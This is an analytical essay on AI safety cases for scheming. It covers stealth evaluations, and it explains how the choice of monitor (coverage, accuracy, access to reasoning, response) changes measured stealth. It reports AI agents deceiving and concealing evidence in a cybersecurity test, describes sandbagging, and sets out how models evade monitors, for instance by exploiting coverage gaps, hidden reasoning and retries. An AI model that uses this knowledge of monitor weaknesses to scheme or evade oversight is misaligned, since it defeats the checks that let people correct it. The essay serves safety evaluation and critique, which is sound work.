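# Stealth evaluations, monitor strength, and the move from inability arguments to control arguments in AI safety cases

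## What are stealth, monitors and safety cases?

A stealth evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something its developer has forbidden without the developer's checks catching it. The concern is scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer does not endorse. A company that wants to deploy a powerful model would like to show that the model is not capable enough to scheme successfully. If the test results no longer support that claim, the company has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop a scheming model, or that its model would not scheme. Engineers call a structured argument for any of these claims a safety case.

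### Scheming and the abilities it takes

An AI system is misaligned when its objectives differ from those its developer intended. People can often correct misalignment when they can see it. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) reserve the word scheming for misaligned systems that hide their misalignment and pursue their own objectives through multi-step plans. Earlier writers used the word for something a model might do during training, but the 2024 definition also covers behaviour that first appears after deployment. Balesni and colleagues list dangers such as a model producing subtly flawed safety research or poisoning its successor's training data.

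A model would need two abilities to do this successfully, according to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The first is stealth, a model's ability to pursue a hidden aim without its overseers noticing, either by finding moments of low oversight or by acting so subtly that the checks miss it. The second is situational awareness, a model's ability to find out and use facts about itself and its deployment. That includes general knowledge of how companies train and oversee models, the skill to apply it to the case at hand, and a readiness to look for missing facts. The tests in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) score two parts of situational awareness separately: whether a model can tell which stage of development it is in, and whether it can spot a monitoring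 script in its environment.

One of DeepMind's five stealth tests shows the usual set-up. A model works as a personal assistant, and its official task is to write to-do lists from a user's email inbox. The testers also give it a secret side task of making the user miss a meeting. An automated check reviews what the assistant did. To succeed, the assistant must make the user miss the meeting and leave no evidence of its part in it.

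### Monitors and oversight

The automated check in that test is an example of a monitor. A monitor is a person, a rule or an AI system that checks a model's actions, its reasoning or both. A rule can be as simple as a filter that stops any email containing a certain word. The monitor is increasingly a second AI model. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors in training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the testing organisation METR.

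Some monitors check only a model's actions and outputs, while others also check its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Oversight is a broader term than monitoring. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses it to cover auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Safety arguments usually assume that some checks are in place before the developer adds any measure aimed at misaligned AI. These assumed checks are called default oversight. Phuong and colleagues use the term for checks that companies already apply to human staff, such as code review and security monitoring.

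### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Safety cases predate modern AI. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their systems were safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to consider the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Practitioners mostly think the method works, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for it, and some critics say it creates false assurance.

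Researchers brought safety cases to advanced AI largely in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published *Safety Cases*, the first of the three founding papers. AISI announced a programme of work on safety cases in August, and the other two papers, by Buhl and colleagues and by Balesni and colleagues, followed in the autumn. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that both Clymer's group and Buhl's justified adopting the method by citing its record in other safety-critical industries. Developers' own policies, called safety frameworks, now commonly require a test of a model's capabilities before safeguards are added, and afterwards either a safety case or an analysis of residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A framework applies to all of a company's leading models, whereas a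 safety case concerns a single system.

A safety case starts from an objective. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer sets out to show that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Claims, which are statements that could be true or false, sit below the objective. The developer gives arguments for why the higher claims follow from the lower ones, and evidence for the claims at the bottom.

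DeepMind's case about scheming is short enough to follow from top to bottom. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Two claims support it:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, which Phuong and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of human ability.
- The model does not have both.

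If the first claim holds, a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect, so the second claim requires only that the model lack one of them. The evidence for the first claim is threat modelling, which analyses how harm could come about. The evidence for the second is the model's scores on the five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness.

Laying the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. A critic can accept every score and still reject the case by describing a route to severe harm that requires little stealth. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn a step in the argument, and much of the work of reviewing a safety case is looking for defeaters.

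### The families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four families. They expect developers to move down the list as models become more powerful.

| Family | What the developer claims | What the developer concedes about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | It might try |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | It might try, and without the safeguards it could succeed |
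| Trustworthiness | The model would not cause a catastrophe, because it reliably behaves as intended | It is capable of causing substantial harm |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | It may be too complex for people to assess unaided |

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker and work out how an unrestricted model could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any model able to carry out those plans should manage. For example, testers cannot safely check whether a model would break into a laboratory's servers to steal another model, but they can give it some background information and ask it to find the weak points in a login system. If the model fails even after training on the task, the developer has evidence of inability. The argument is strongest when the model also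 fails much easier versions, because that leaves a margin for improvements after release.

Clymer and colleagues think this can be strong evidence but will not last. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on any sensible list. A control argument can still hold at that point because it takes into account the restrictions around the model. The developer cautiously assumes that an untrusted model follows the best plan available to it, and then assesses whether that plan would get past the safeguards. The idea appeared earlier under other names, including in work from the early 2010s on "boxing" AI systems and monitoring their output.

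Balesni and colleagues adapt these families to scheming, and they say alignment where Clymer's group says trustworthiness. They tie the arguments together with a product of three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

Each argument is meant to show that one factor is small. "Scheming inability" addresses the first factor: it is the claim that the model cannot do the reasoning that scheming requires. Alignment arguments address the second. Two arguments address the third: "harm inability" is the claim that a scheming model could do no serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it, and "harm control" is the claim that the safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues offer the formula as a way of organising the reasoning, and do not expect anyone to fill in trustworthy numbers.

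Without an inability argument, a developer has to rely on the other two factors. Suppose the acceptable risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, a figure that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. Once a model plainly can scheme, the first factor is 1, so the other two must multiply to less than 0.001. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues did not think that alignment arguments could be the main support of a safety case, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong one, or whether anyone could. That left developers relying mostly on the third factor, control. Control arguments may also work only for a time. Like inability arguments, they need the model's abilities to stay below some level, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that both will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

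### Why testers tell the model to be covert

The distinction between capability and propensity separates the families. A model is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, while its propensities are its behavioural tendencies, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) puts it. A model may know how to guide someone through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. In its tests, *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely decoupled from how safely models behave under pressure.

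An incident at AISI in 2026 is an example of propensity. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that the model, Anthropic's Mythos, had used deception and tried to conceal evidence without specific instructions.

In stealth tests, by contrast, Phuong and colleagues explicitly tell the model to pursue the side task and keep it hidden. They do this because they want to support the claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. A well-behaved model that nobody had asked to deceive anyone would score zero even if it were capable of stealth, so the instruction is meant to remove willingness from the measurement. This does not always work. OpenAI's o1 model refused to take part in the missed-meeting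 test, so the researchers have no score for it. When a model does pass, the result is not evidence that it would scheme without being told to.

A model that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked badly. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). However much effort they put in, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on what the model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a harmful capability.

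A third explanation for failure is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two forms. A model might hide a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions on its use, or it might hold back effort on work that safety depends on, such as looking for flaws in code. The first form is the one that matters for stealth tests, and it poses a problem because a model skilled at hiding things from its overseers might also be able to hide that skill.

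### The missing half of a stealth claim

Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold for a model running on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. Stealth doesn't fit this requirement well, since a model on an unmonitored server has nobody to hide from. When Phuong and colleagues argue that a model lacks the stealth to cause severe harm, they explicitly assume oversight about as strong as a human would face in the same job. They class this as an inability argument, but it depends partly on code reviewers and security staff doing their work.

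Whether a model can evade monitoring depends on who or what is monitoring it. The same personal assistant may evade a user who never opens the activity log but be caught by a colleague who reads it every evening.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers ran into this problem when they examined DeepMind's argument. DeepMind's claim was about "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight, or even whether the phrase covered all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The checks would be very different under each reading, and a model might get past some of them and not others, so "this model cannot evade oversight" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which checks are meant.

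## How does the choice of monitor change a stealth result?

A little notation keeps both the model and the checks it faces in view. Write

s(M, O) = the chance that model M completes a side task unnoticed under oversight O

Here M is the model together with the tools and prompts that the testers gave it. O covers who or what checks the model's work, how much of it they check, how much of it they can see, and what they do when they find something. Testers who publish a single percentage for "stealth" have fixed O, whether or not they mention it.

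The score splits into two factors:

s(M, O) = P(M completes the side task) × P(nobody notices, if M completes it)

Both factors can depend on the oversight, since heavy restrictions may stop a model from finishing the job. For simplicity, this example holds the first factor fixed and uses invented numbers. Suppose a company calls a model too stealthy when s(M, O) exceeds 5 per cent, and its model completes the side task in 40 per cent of attempts.

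| Oversight | Share of completed side tasks it catches | s(M, O) | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional spot checks | 50% | 40% × 50% = 20% | Too stealthy |
| A cheap AI monitor | 80% | 40% × 20% = 8% | Too stealthy |
| A better AI monitor | 90% | 40% × 10% = 4% | Acceptable |

The model is the same in every row. It falls below the threshold if the monitor catches more than 87.5 per cent of the completed side tasks, and above it if the monitor catches less. A company could therefore get a reassuring result, or a critic an alarming one, by choosing the monitor.

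A value of s(M, O) should also be reported with the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every run catches every side task and brings the score to zero, but it would be useless in practice. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, METR sets each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flags 5 per cent of runs in which the model had no side task, then compares how many side tasks the monitors catch.

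### Five tests, five monitors

Phuong and colleagues published their five stealth tests in 2025, and a conference version appeared in 2026. All five follow the pattern of the missed-meeting test, but each has its own check on what the model does.

| Test | Official task and side task | Check | Human baseline (sample size) | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed meeting ("cover your tracks") | Write to-do lists from an inbox; make the user miss a meeting | Automated review of the evidence left behind | 5 | None |
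| Hiring ("decision sabotage") | Advise on a hire; get the weaker candidate chosen | The person taking the advice | 34 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Support tickets ("strategic rule breaking") | Resolve customers' tickets; break the rules to work faster | Occasional automated checks, with penalties | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Some emails scanned ("oversight pattern") | Send emails; include forbidden information | A rule that never errs but covers only some emails | 7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
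| All emails scanned ("classifier evasion") | Send emails; include forbidden information | An AI monitor that covers every email but can err | 18 | None |

The plan was for each model to attempt each test 50 times. The hiring test needed a human participant for every session, so its numbers differ, with 53 sessions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 109 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The email tests had two variants where the monitor scanned some emails and eight where it scanned all of them. The published rates are averages across the variants.

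None of the monitors could read the models' reasoning. Phuong and colleagues withheld it because they want their safety case to hold even if a developer takes no special measures against misaligned AI. A developer that does read its models' reasoning has stronger monitoring than these tests used and should expect lower stealth scores.

Passing a stealth test is bad news for the developer. When a test records only success or failure, a model passes if its success rate exceeds that of the top 50 per cent of the people who tried the same test. When a test gives a score, the model's median must exceed the average score of those people. Phuong and colleagues chose the median because a model that consistently scores like the best humans worries them more than one that rarely does.

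The safety argument refers to the 95th percentile of human ability, but the bar is set lower, at the better half of the participants. The stated reason is the small samples. With five participants, the better half is only two or three people, too few to identify a 95th percentile. The lower bar is more cautious because models clear it more easily.

The Inspect Evals page for *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the public version of four of the tests, describes a looser rule, under which a model passes if it succeeds in at least one of 50 trials. By that standard, every model with a recorded success rate would have passed the test in which the monitor scans all emails, whereas none passed under the rule that Phuong and colleagues give.

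### How many tests did the models pass?

Phuong and colleagues write that current models pass two of the five tests, but in their results table at least one model passed each of three: the hiring test, the support-ticket test and the test with some emails scanned. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two tests, and no model passed more.

The mismatch comes from one row, in which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passes the support-ticket test with a score of 49 per cent. Phuong and colleagues also report average scores below 20 out of 100 on the missed-meeting test, while the table gives Deep Think 65, and their conclusion refers to five models, although they list seven. They may have added Deep Think's results after writing the discussion. "Two of five" is correct for the best single model but too low as a count of the tests that at least one model can pass.

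The table is also missing some results. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have results for the hiring test, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single pass is out of four tests. OpenAI's o1 refused the missed-meeting task, so it has results for only three. Even if every missing result had been a pass, no model would have passed more than two tests, and Phuong and colleagues treat four as the danger threshold for the whole suite.

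Google DeepMind has since run the stealth tests on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model's performance as similar. These four are presumably the tests that need no human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed one of those four, so its overall score of two out of five doesn't imply that the newer models did worse.

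However, the two models probably passed different tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the one in which the monitor scanned some of the emails. Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower on that test than the Gemini 2.5 models, although its scores on the other tests were similar to theirs. The totals don't show that the newer model did much worse against this kind of monitor. Google DeepMind does not explain the drop. It looked for signs that Gemini 3 Pro was deliberately underperforming and found none, though in some transcripts the model had recognised that its environment was artificial.

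### Two ways of scanning email

The email tests come closest to showing one model under two kinds of oversight. In both, the model sends emails for a company and has the secret aim of including information that the company's policies forbid. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these results:

| | Some emails scanned, no errors | All emails scanned, some errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35.4% | 15.5% |
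| 95% confidence interval | 26.6% to 45.2% | 12.3% to 19.4% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

s(Gemini 2.5 Pro, O) is 0.354 in one column and 0.155 in the other. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A company with an absolute limit of, say, 25 per cent would have cleared the model on one test and rejected it on the other.

Against this model, gaps in coverage weaken a monitor more than errors in judgement do. A monitor that sometimes makes mistakes can therefore be stronger than one that never does but covers less.

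However, some of the 20 points may come from the task, because Phuong and colleagues changed the exact task along with the monitor. They also averaged over two variants in one case and eight in the other. The human bars differed as well. People succeeded 56 per cent of the time when the monitor scanned everything. Phuong and colleagues do not print the figure for the monitor with gaps, but it must lie between 23.0 per cent, where Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, and 34.0 per cent, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed.

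Inspect Evals, which maintains the public version of the tests, also warns that a less capable monitor can make the test with all emails scanned much easier to beat. In that test, an AI model judges each email. Changing only the judge would show how much the result depends on the monitor, but the page gives no figures for this comparison, and the maintainers tried only Google's models as judges.

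### A result where only the monitor's view changes

In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, AI agents worked on six software tasks, each combined with one of nine smaller side tasks that they had to keep hidden. A monitoring model read the record of each run, without the instruction about the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something besides the main task. METR counts a run as "uncaught" if the agent completed the side task and the monitor raised no alarm. The share of uncaught runs is an estimate of s(M, O).

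For OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, METR compared monitors that could see the agent's reasoning with monitors that could not. These are the average catch rates on runs where the agent completed its side task:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | Reasoning visible to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

Monitors missed 48 per cent of GPT-5's completed side tasks when they saw only its actions and outputs, and 20 per cent when they also saw its reasoning. METR originally reported a gap of more than 50 points and corrected the figures in July 2026, but the older numbers still appear.

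I trust the direction of the effect in this comparison more than its size. The 52 per cent and 80 per cent figures may come from different sets of runs, because for technical reasons METR could show the monitors an agent's reasoning only on tasks that were already public, and some records were too long for a monitor to process. The alarm levels are also noisy. Each rests on about six of 120 innocent runs, and for some pairs of agent and monitor the resulting uncertainty spans about 50 points.

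The gain from seeing the reasoning also depended on the agent, at 28 points against GPT-5 and only 6 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this is because the monitors got only a summary of Claude's reasoning and already caught Claude often without it. The two results do not cover the same set of runs, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that testers cannot adjust for a change of monitor by adding or subtracting the same amount for every model.

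METR also had monitors of differing capability read the agents' records, and the more capable monitors caught more. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When the agent's reasoning was hidden, its chance of going unnoticed rose with the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. A stealth score measured in 2025 against a 2025 monitor can therefore go out of date as either agents or monitors improve.

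In *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each environment combines a harmless main task with a harmful side task. The two best agents had success rates of 27 and 15 per cent when Claude 3.6 Sonnet was the monitor. These rates depend on the monitor, and because the paper names it, a later tester can repeat the measurement with a different one. The agents' successes also depended heavily on having space to reason that the monitor could not see.

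### Why monitors have no single order of strength

Monitors differ in at least four ways, and models differ in which of the four gives them trouble. A monitor that is harder than another for one model may therefore not be harder for every model, so monitors can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Without such a scale, a model's failure against a seemingly weak monitor doesn't show that it would fail against all stronger ones, and one test is not enough.

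Two monitors with the same catch rate can differ in coverage and accuracy. Suppose that one monitor scans 60 per cent of emails and never errs, while another scans all of them and recognises 60 per cent of the forbidden ones. If the forbidden emails are scattered at random, each monitor catches 60 per cent of them. But finding moments of low oversight helps a model only against the first monitor, which has gaps, and acting subtly helps only against the second, which makes mistakes, so a model that is good at just one of these will find one monitor easier to evade than the other.

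The effect of a monitor's accuracy also depends on the length of the side task. If a monitor catches 60 per cent of forbidden emails and its errors are independent, a side task of one email succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but a side task of five emails succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. Real monitors may repeat the same error, which would make long side tasks succeed more often than this. METR found no convincing relation between task length and catch rate, probably because it had so few tasks.

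A monitor's access to information is separate from its ability to judge that information. GPT-5's results show how much access to a model's reasoning can help, but OpenAI's researchers warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this advantage may be fragile, because changes in training or scale could make the reasoning less informative. The same monitor, with the same kind of access, could then catch less of the next model's misbehavior.

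Finally, monitors differ in when they act and what happens after they catch a violation. METR's monitors read each record once, after the run. In the email test where some emails were scanned, the participants and the models learned when an attempt had failed and could try again until they ran out of tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successful runs included repeated failures. A security team that suspended the assistant at the first violation would have ended those runs, so the 35.4 per cent partly reflects the retries the test allowed. If a model gets past a monitor 5 per cent of the time on any one try, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries is about 40 per cent.

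The two tests appear to rank Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders for stealth. On the missed-meeting test, Deep Think scored 65 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18. On the email test with some emails scanned, Deep Think succeeded 0 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.4 per cent. Deep Think had fewer attempts than the other models, and its interval on the email test runs from 0 to 28 per cent, which makes the reversal less certain. The tasks also differ, so part of the gap on either test may reflect skills other than stealth.

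Some monitors can still be ranked. One monitor can reasonably be called stronger than another if it covers everything the other covers, sees at least as much, judges at least as well and responds at least as quickly. METR's monitors fit this description fairly well. They read the same kind of record at the same point, differed mainly in capability, and could be roughly ordered by strength. It is harder to say which monitor is stronger when a developer tests against one kind and deploys another, such as one that covers less but judges more accurately.

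*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of a top human on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. One of its suggestions is that the developer either test the whole deployed system, including its tools, monitors and review procedures, or narrow the claim to what it tested.

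### Does comparison with humans remove the dependence?

Phuong and colleagues compare the model with people who face the same monitor, rather than with an absolute limit such as 5 per cent. This appears to remove the effect of monitor strength, because people will also do well against a lax monitor, which raises the score the model is compared with.

This works under one condition. Suppose that s(M, O) is the product of a number for the model's skill and a number for the monitor's laxity, and that the same holds for a person H:

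s(M, O) = a(M) × b(O) and s(H, O) = a(H) × b(O)

Dividing the model's success rate by the human rate cancels b(O) and leaves a(M) / a(H), which is the same under every monitor. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time and people 40 per cent. A stricter monitor that halves both rates gives 10 and 20 per cent, and the model still fails. But if the stricter monitor cuts the human rate to 8 per cent and the model's only to 10, the model passes and looks more dangerous by comparison, although it succeeds half as often as before.

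The email tests suggest that the condition does not hold. When the monitor scanned every email, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was about 0.28 times the human rate. When the monitor had gaps, the model did better than the human bar. The monitor with gaps was harder for people than the one that made mistakes, but easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A common factor b(O) would produce the opposite pattern, though this is suggestive evidence at best because the two human samples had only 7 and 18 people and the tasks differed.

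The hiring test gives a clearer reason for doubt, because Phuong and colleagues measured how response speed affected the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the weaker candidate chosen without arousing suspicion in 43 per cent of sessions, compared with 32 per cent for human researchers playing the same part. The humans typed slowly, and participants remarked on this unprompted in 17 per cent of those sessions. Phuong and colleagues think that participants relied less on a slow assistant. When they delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, its success rate fell by 8 percentage points, which accounts for most of the gap. The original difference was also not statistically significant.

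So the model's lead came largely from speed. A fast assistant will also be fast in real use, so the lead matters for measuring danger if speed helps the model mislead people. But the result is a misleading measure of stealth, and the external reviewers therefore regard the hiring test as weak evidence about stealth. They say the same of the test with some emails scanned, the only other test that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed.

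Human baselines can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The support-ticket test is long and complicated, and the five people who took it scored unexpectedly low. Phuong and colleagues suspect that these participants worked less diligently than the models did, and that the true gap between the best humans and AI is larger than the scores indicate. Deep Think may have passed the test partly because the participants' low effort lowered the baseline.

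If the test hampers people more than models, the human bar drops, models pass too easily, and the developer worries too much. The opposite error is more dangerous to a safety case. A monitor might happen to be good at catching AI models' mistakes and bad at catching people's. Models would then fall well short of the human bar, and the developer would conclude that they lacked stealth, even though a different monitor in deployment might miss the models' mistakes.

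Testers could check whether human-relative scoring removes the dependence on the monitor by running people and models against several monitors on the same task. If the ratio between their success rates holds steady, the scoring has removed the dependence for the range of monitors tested; otherwise, testers have to report the result for each monitor separately. Even a steady ratio shows only how a model compares with a person, so a claim about harm also requires assuming that AI is overseen like an employee.

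## How strong an overseer should a stealth threshold assume?

Tests can measure how well a model hides what it does. To call a model safe, a company also has to say how much stealth the model would need to cause serious damage, which depends on who would be watching. Phuong and colleagues set this threshold at the 95th percentile of human ability, based on a comparison with employees.

### From employees to models

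With the assumptions about oversight written out, Google DeepMind's case has seven steps:

1. Checks such as code review and security monitoring have stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies.
2. Companies will check AI models at least as closely as they check employees.
3. AI models resemble people in the ways that matter for these checks.
4. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm.
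5. It would also need basic situational awareness, because it has to understand its circumstances to choose a strategy that works.
6. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
7. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The test scores are relevant only to step 6. The stealth level in step 4 comes from claims about companies and their staff. If ordinary checks are weaker than claimed, a model could do badly on every stealth test and still have enough stealth to be dangerous.

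If severe harm requires situational awareness, a model without it is safe however weak the oversight. But Phuong and colleagues expected models to improve at this soon, and once a model has basic situational awareness, the case depends entirely on stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also questions whether "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. The sources DeepMind cites as expert consensus suggest that situational awareness matters and comes in degrees, but they don't establish that minimum.

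The 95th percentile is also not very exclusive, since one person in twenty is above it. At a company with Google's 185,000 employees, that would be about 9,250 people, if its staff are typical of the population Phuong and colleagues have in mind. Many of them would lack the access to do much damage, and the safety case treats top-human stealth as necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. Even so, if thousands of employees have that level of stealth and almost none of them wreck the company, oversight is probably not the only reason. Most have no wish to, and the rest would risk losing their jobs and going to prison.

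The safety case can't rely on either of these restraints, because it assumes a misaligned model. It depends on how often the checks stop someone who tries, which can't be worked out from a low number of successful saboteurs. If a company has had one successful saboteur, its checks may have stopped nine of the ten people who tried, or only one of two.

### What the external reviewers found missing

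Six reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the authors' natural wish to confirm their own argument. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group compared doubts. They then went through the argument step by step, looking for defeaters. They also built their own model of a deployed AI system, worked out routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-arguments, one of them about human oversight.

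DeepMind labels its evidence for the employee premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind it, only a short paragraph that they describe as an intuitive analogy. The published case doesn't answer their questions about who reviews the model's work, who can block an action, how quickly anyone can step in and who can switch the model off. DeepMind may have internal documents that do, but the reviewers had little contact with the company beyond a clarification of the top claim and comments on a late draft. Phuong and colleagues call the case a template. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve a deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard.

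The reviewers' other objections concern differences between AI systems and employees. Volume is the easiest difference to quantify. Suppose a team can read 1,000 code changes a week and catches 90 per cent of the harmful changes it reads. If employees write 1,000 changes, the team catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. If AI agents write 10,000 and the team reads a random tenth, it catches 9 per cent. The team reviews each change as well as before, but a saboteur now needs much less skill to get past it. If the team tries to read everything, it will tire and miss more.

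Copies of one model also share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they tend to make the same mistakes. Code review works partly because colleagues differ, and one engineer notices what another overlooked. A company that uses one copy of a model to write code and another to review it loses some of this benefit. But if the company catches one copy misbehaving, it has good reason to suspend all of them.

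Human overseers also have weaknesses. They can trust a computer's output too readily, stop paying attention to frequent alerts, rush under time pressure or be persuaded by the model. In DeepMind's hiring test, which the reviewers cite as evidence of persuasion, the two models swayed decisions undetected 43 and 45 per cent of the time. The reviewers misreport this as 35 to 56 per cent. The 35 per cent is for human researchers who played the assistant, and the 56 per cent includes sessions in which participants became suspicious. The corrected figures still support the concern about persuasion, because participants without a sabotaging assistant almost always chose the better candidate.

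DeepMind had already listed several of these doubts. It noted that AI may act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than any employee, or write code that people cannot follow. Companies may also oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff, because of the volume of work or the cost. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the safety case can hold while these doubts are unresolved. DeepMind expects it to hold in the near future. The reviewers answer that DeepMind would first have to estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

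### Do accidents count against a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers also looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimated loss of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each company released a bad change through a trusted channel and its ordinary controls failed to stop it, so neither incident required covert skill.

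Whether these count as severe harm depends on the definition, and DeepMind's case does not give one. The reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike meets that definition, but Knight Capital does not. An earlier DeepMind paper describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even CrowdStrike may fall short of that.

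Read literally, DeepMind's supporting claim is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one large enough accident refutes it. But the safety case depends only on the narrower claim that people who intend severe harm cannot cause it under that oversight. An accident is weaker evidence against this claim, because engineers make huge numbers of changes and very few end in disaster, so a saboteur could not rely on chance. To repeat the CrowdStrike failure on purpose, someone would have to know which fault would cause the damage and get it past testing, and the preparation might expose them.

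In other ways sabotage may be easier than the accidents suggest. Companies design many of their tests to catch honest mistakes, and a saboteur can choose a fault to evade them. A saboteur may also only need to stay hidden until the damage is done. The CrowdStrike crash was obvious, but by then the update was already on the machines. In DeepMind's missed-meeting test, the model must also leave no evidence afterwards.

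How much stealth a saboteur needs therefore depends on how quickly the harm occurs compared with the response. A top-human threshold is plausible for someone who wants to skew a company's safety research and has to avoid suspicion for months or years, but much less plausible for a single change that does its damage in 45 minutes.

The reviewers only briefly mention a third incident that fits their argument better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised positions. He was trying to make money rather than harm the bank, but he deliberately deceived its ordinary controls, and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that he must have been among the most skilled, but nobody measured his stealth. If every successful saboteur counts as highly skilled because he succeeded, no incident could refute the premise.

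Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a follow-up to the external review that Barrett led. They tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. They first assumed that oversight works as well on AI as on employees, then withdrew the assumption. It contained no quantity, and no measurement could count against it.

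### Lower the threshold or prove the oversight

To address the problems of speed and opportunity, the external reviewers recommend that DeepMind either lower the stealth threshold below top-human level or make a stronger claim about oversight of AI agents.

Lowering the threshold would remove the safety margin in the stealth tests, where a model only has to beat the better half of the human participants to pass. If the true danger level were the stealth of an average employee, a model could fail the tests while already having enough stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind would have to lower the pass mark too, and more models would pass.

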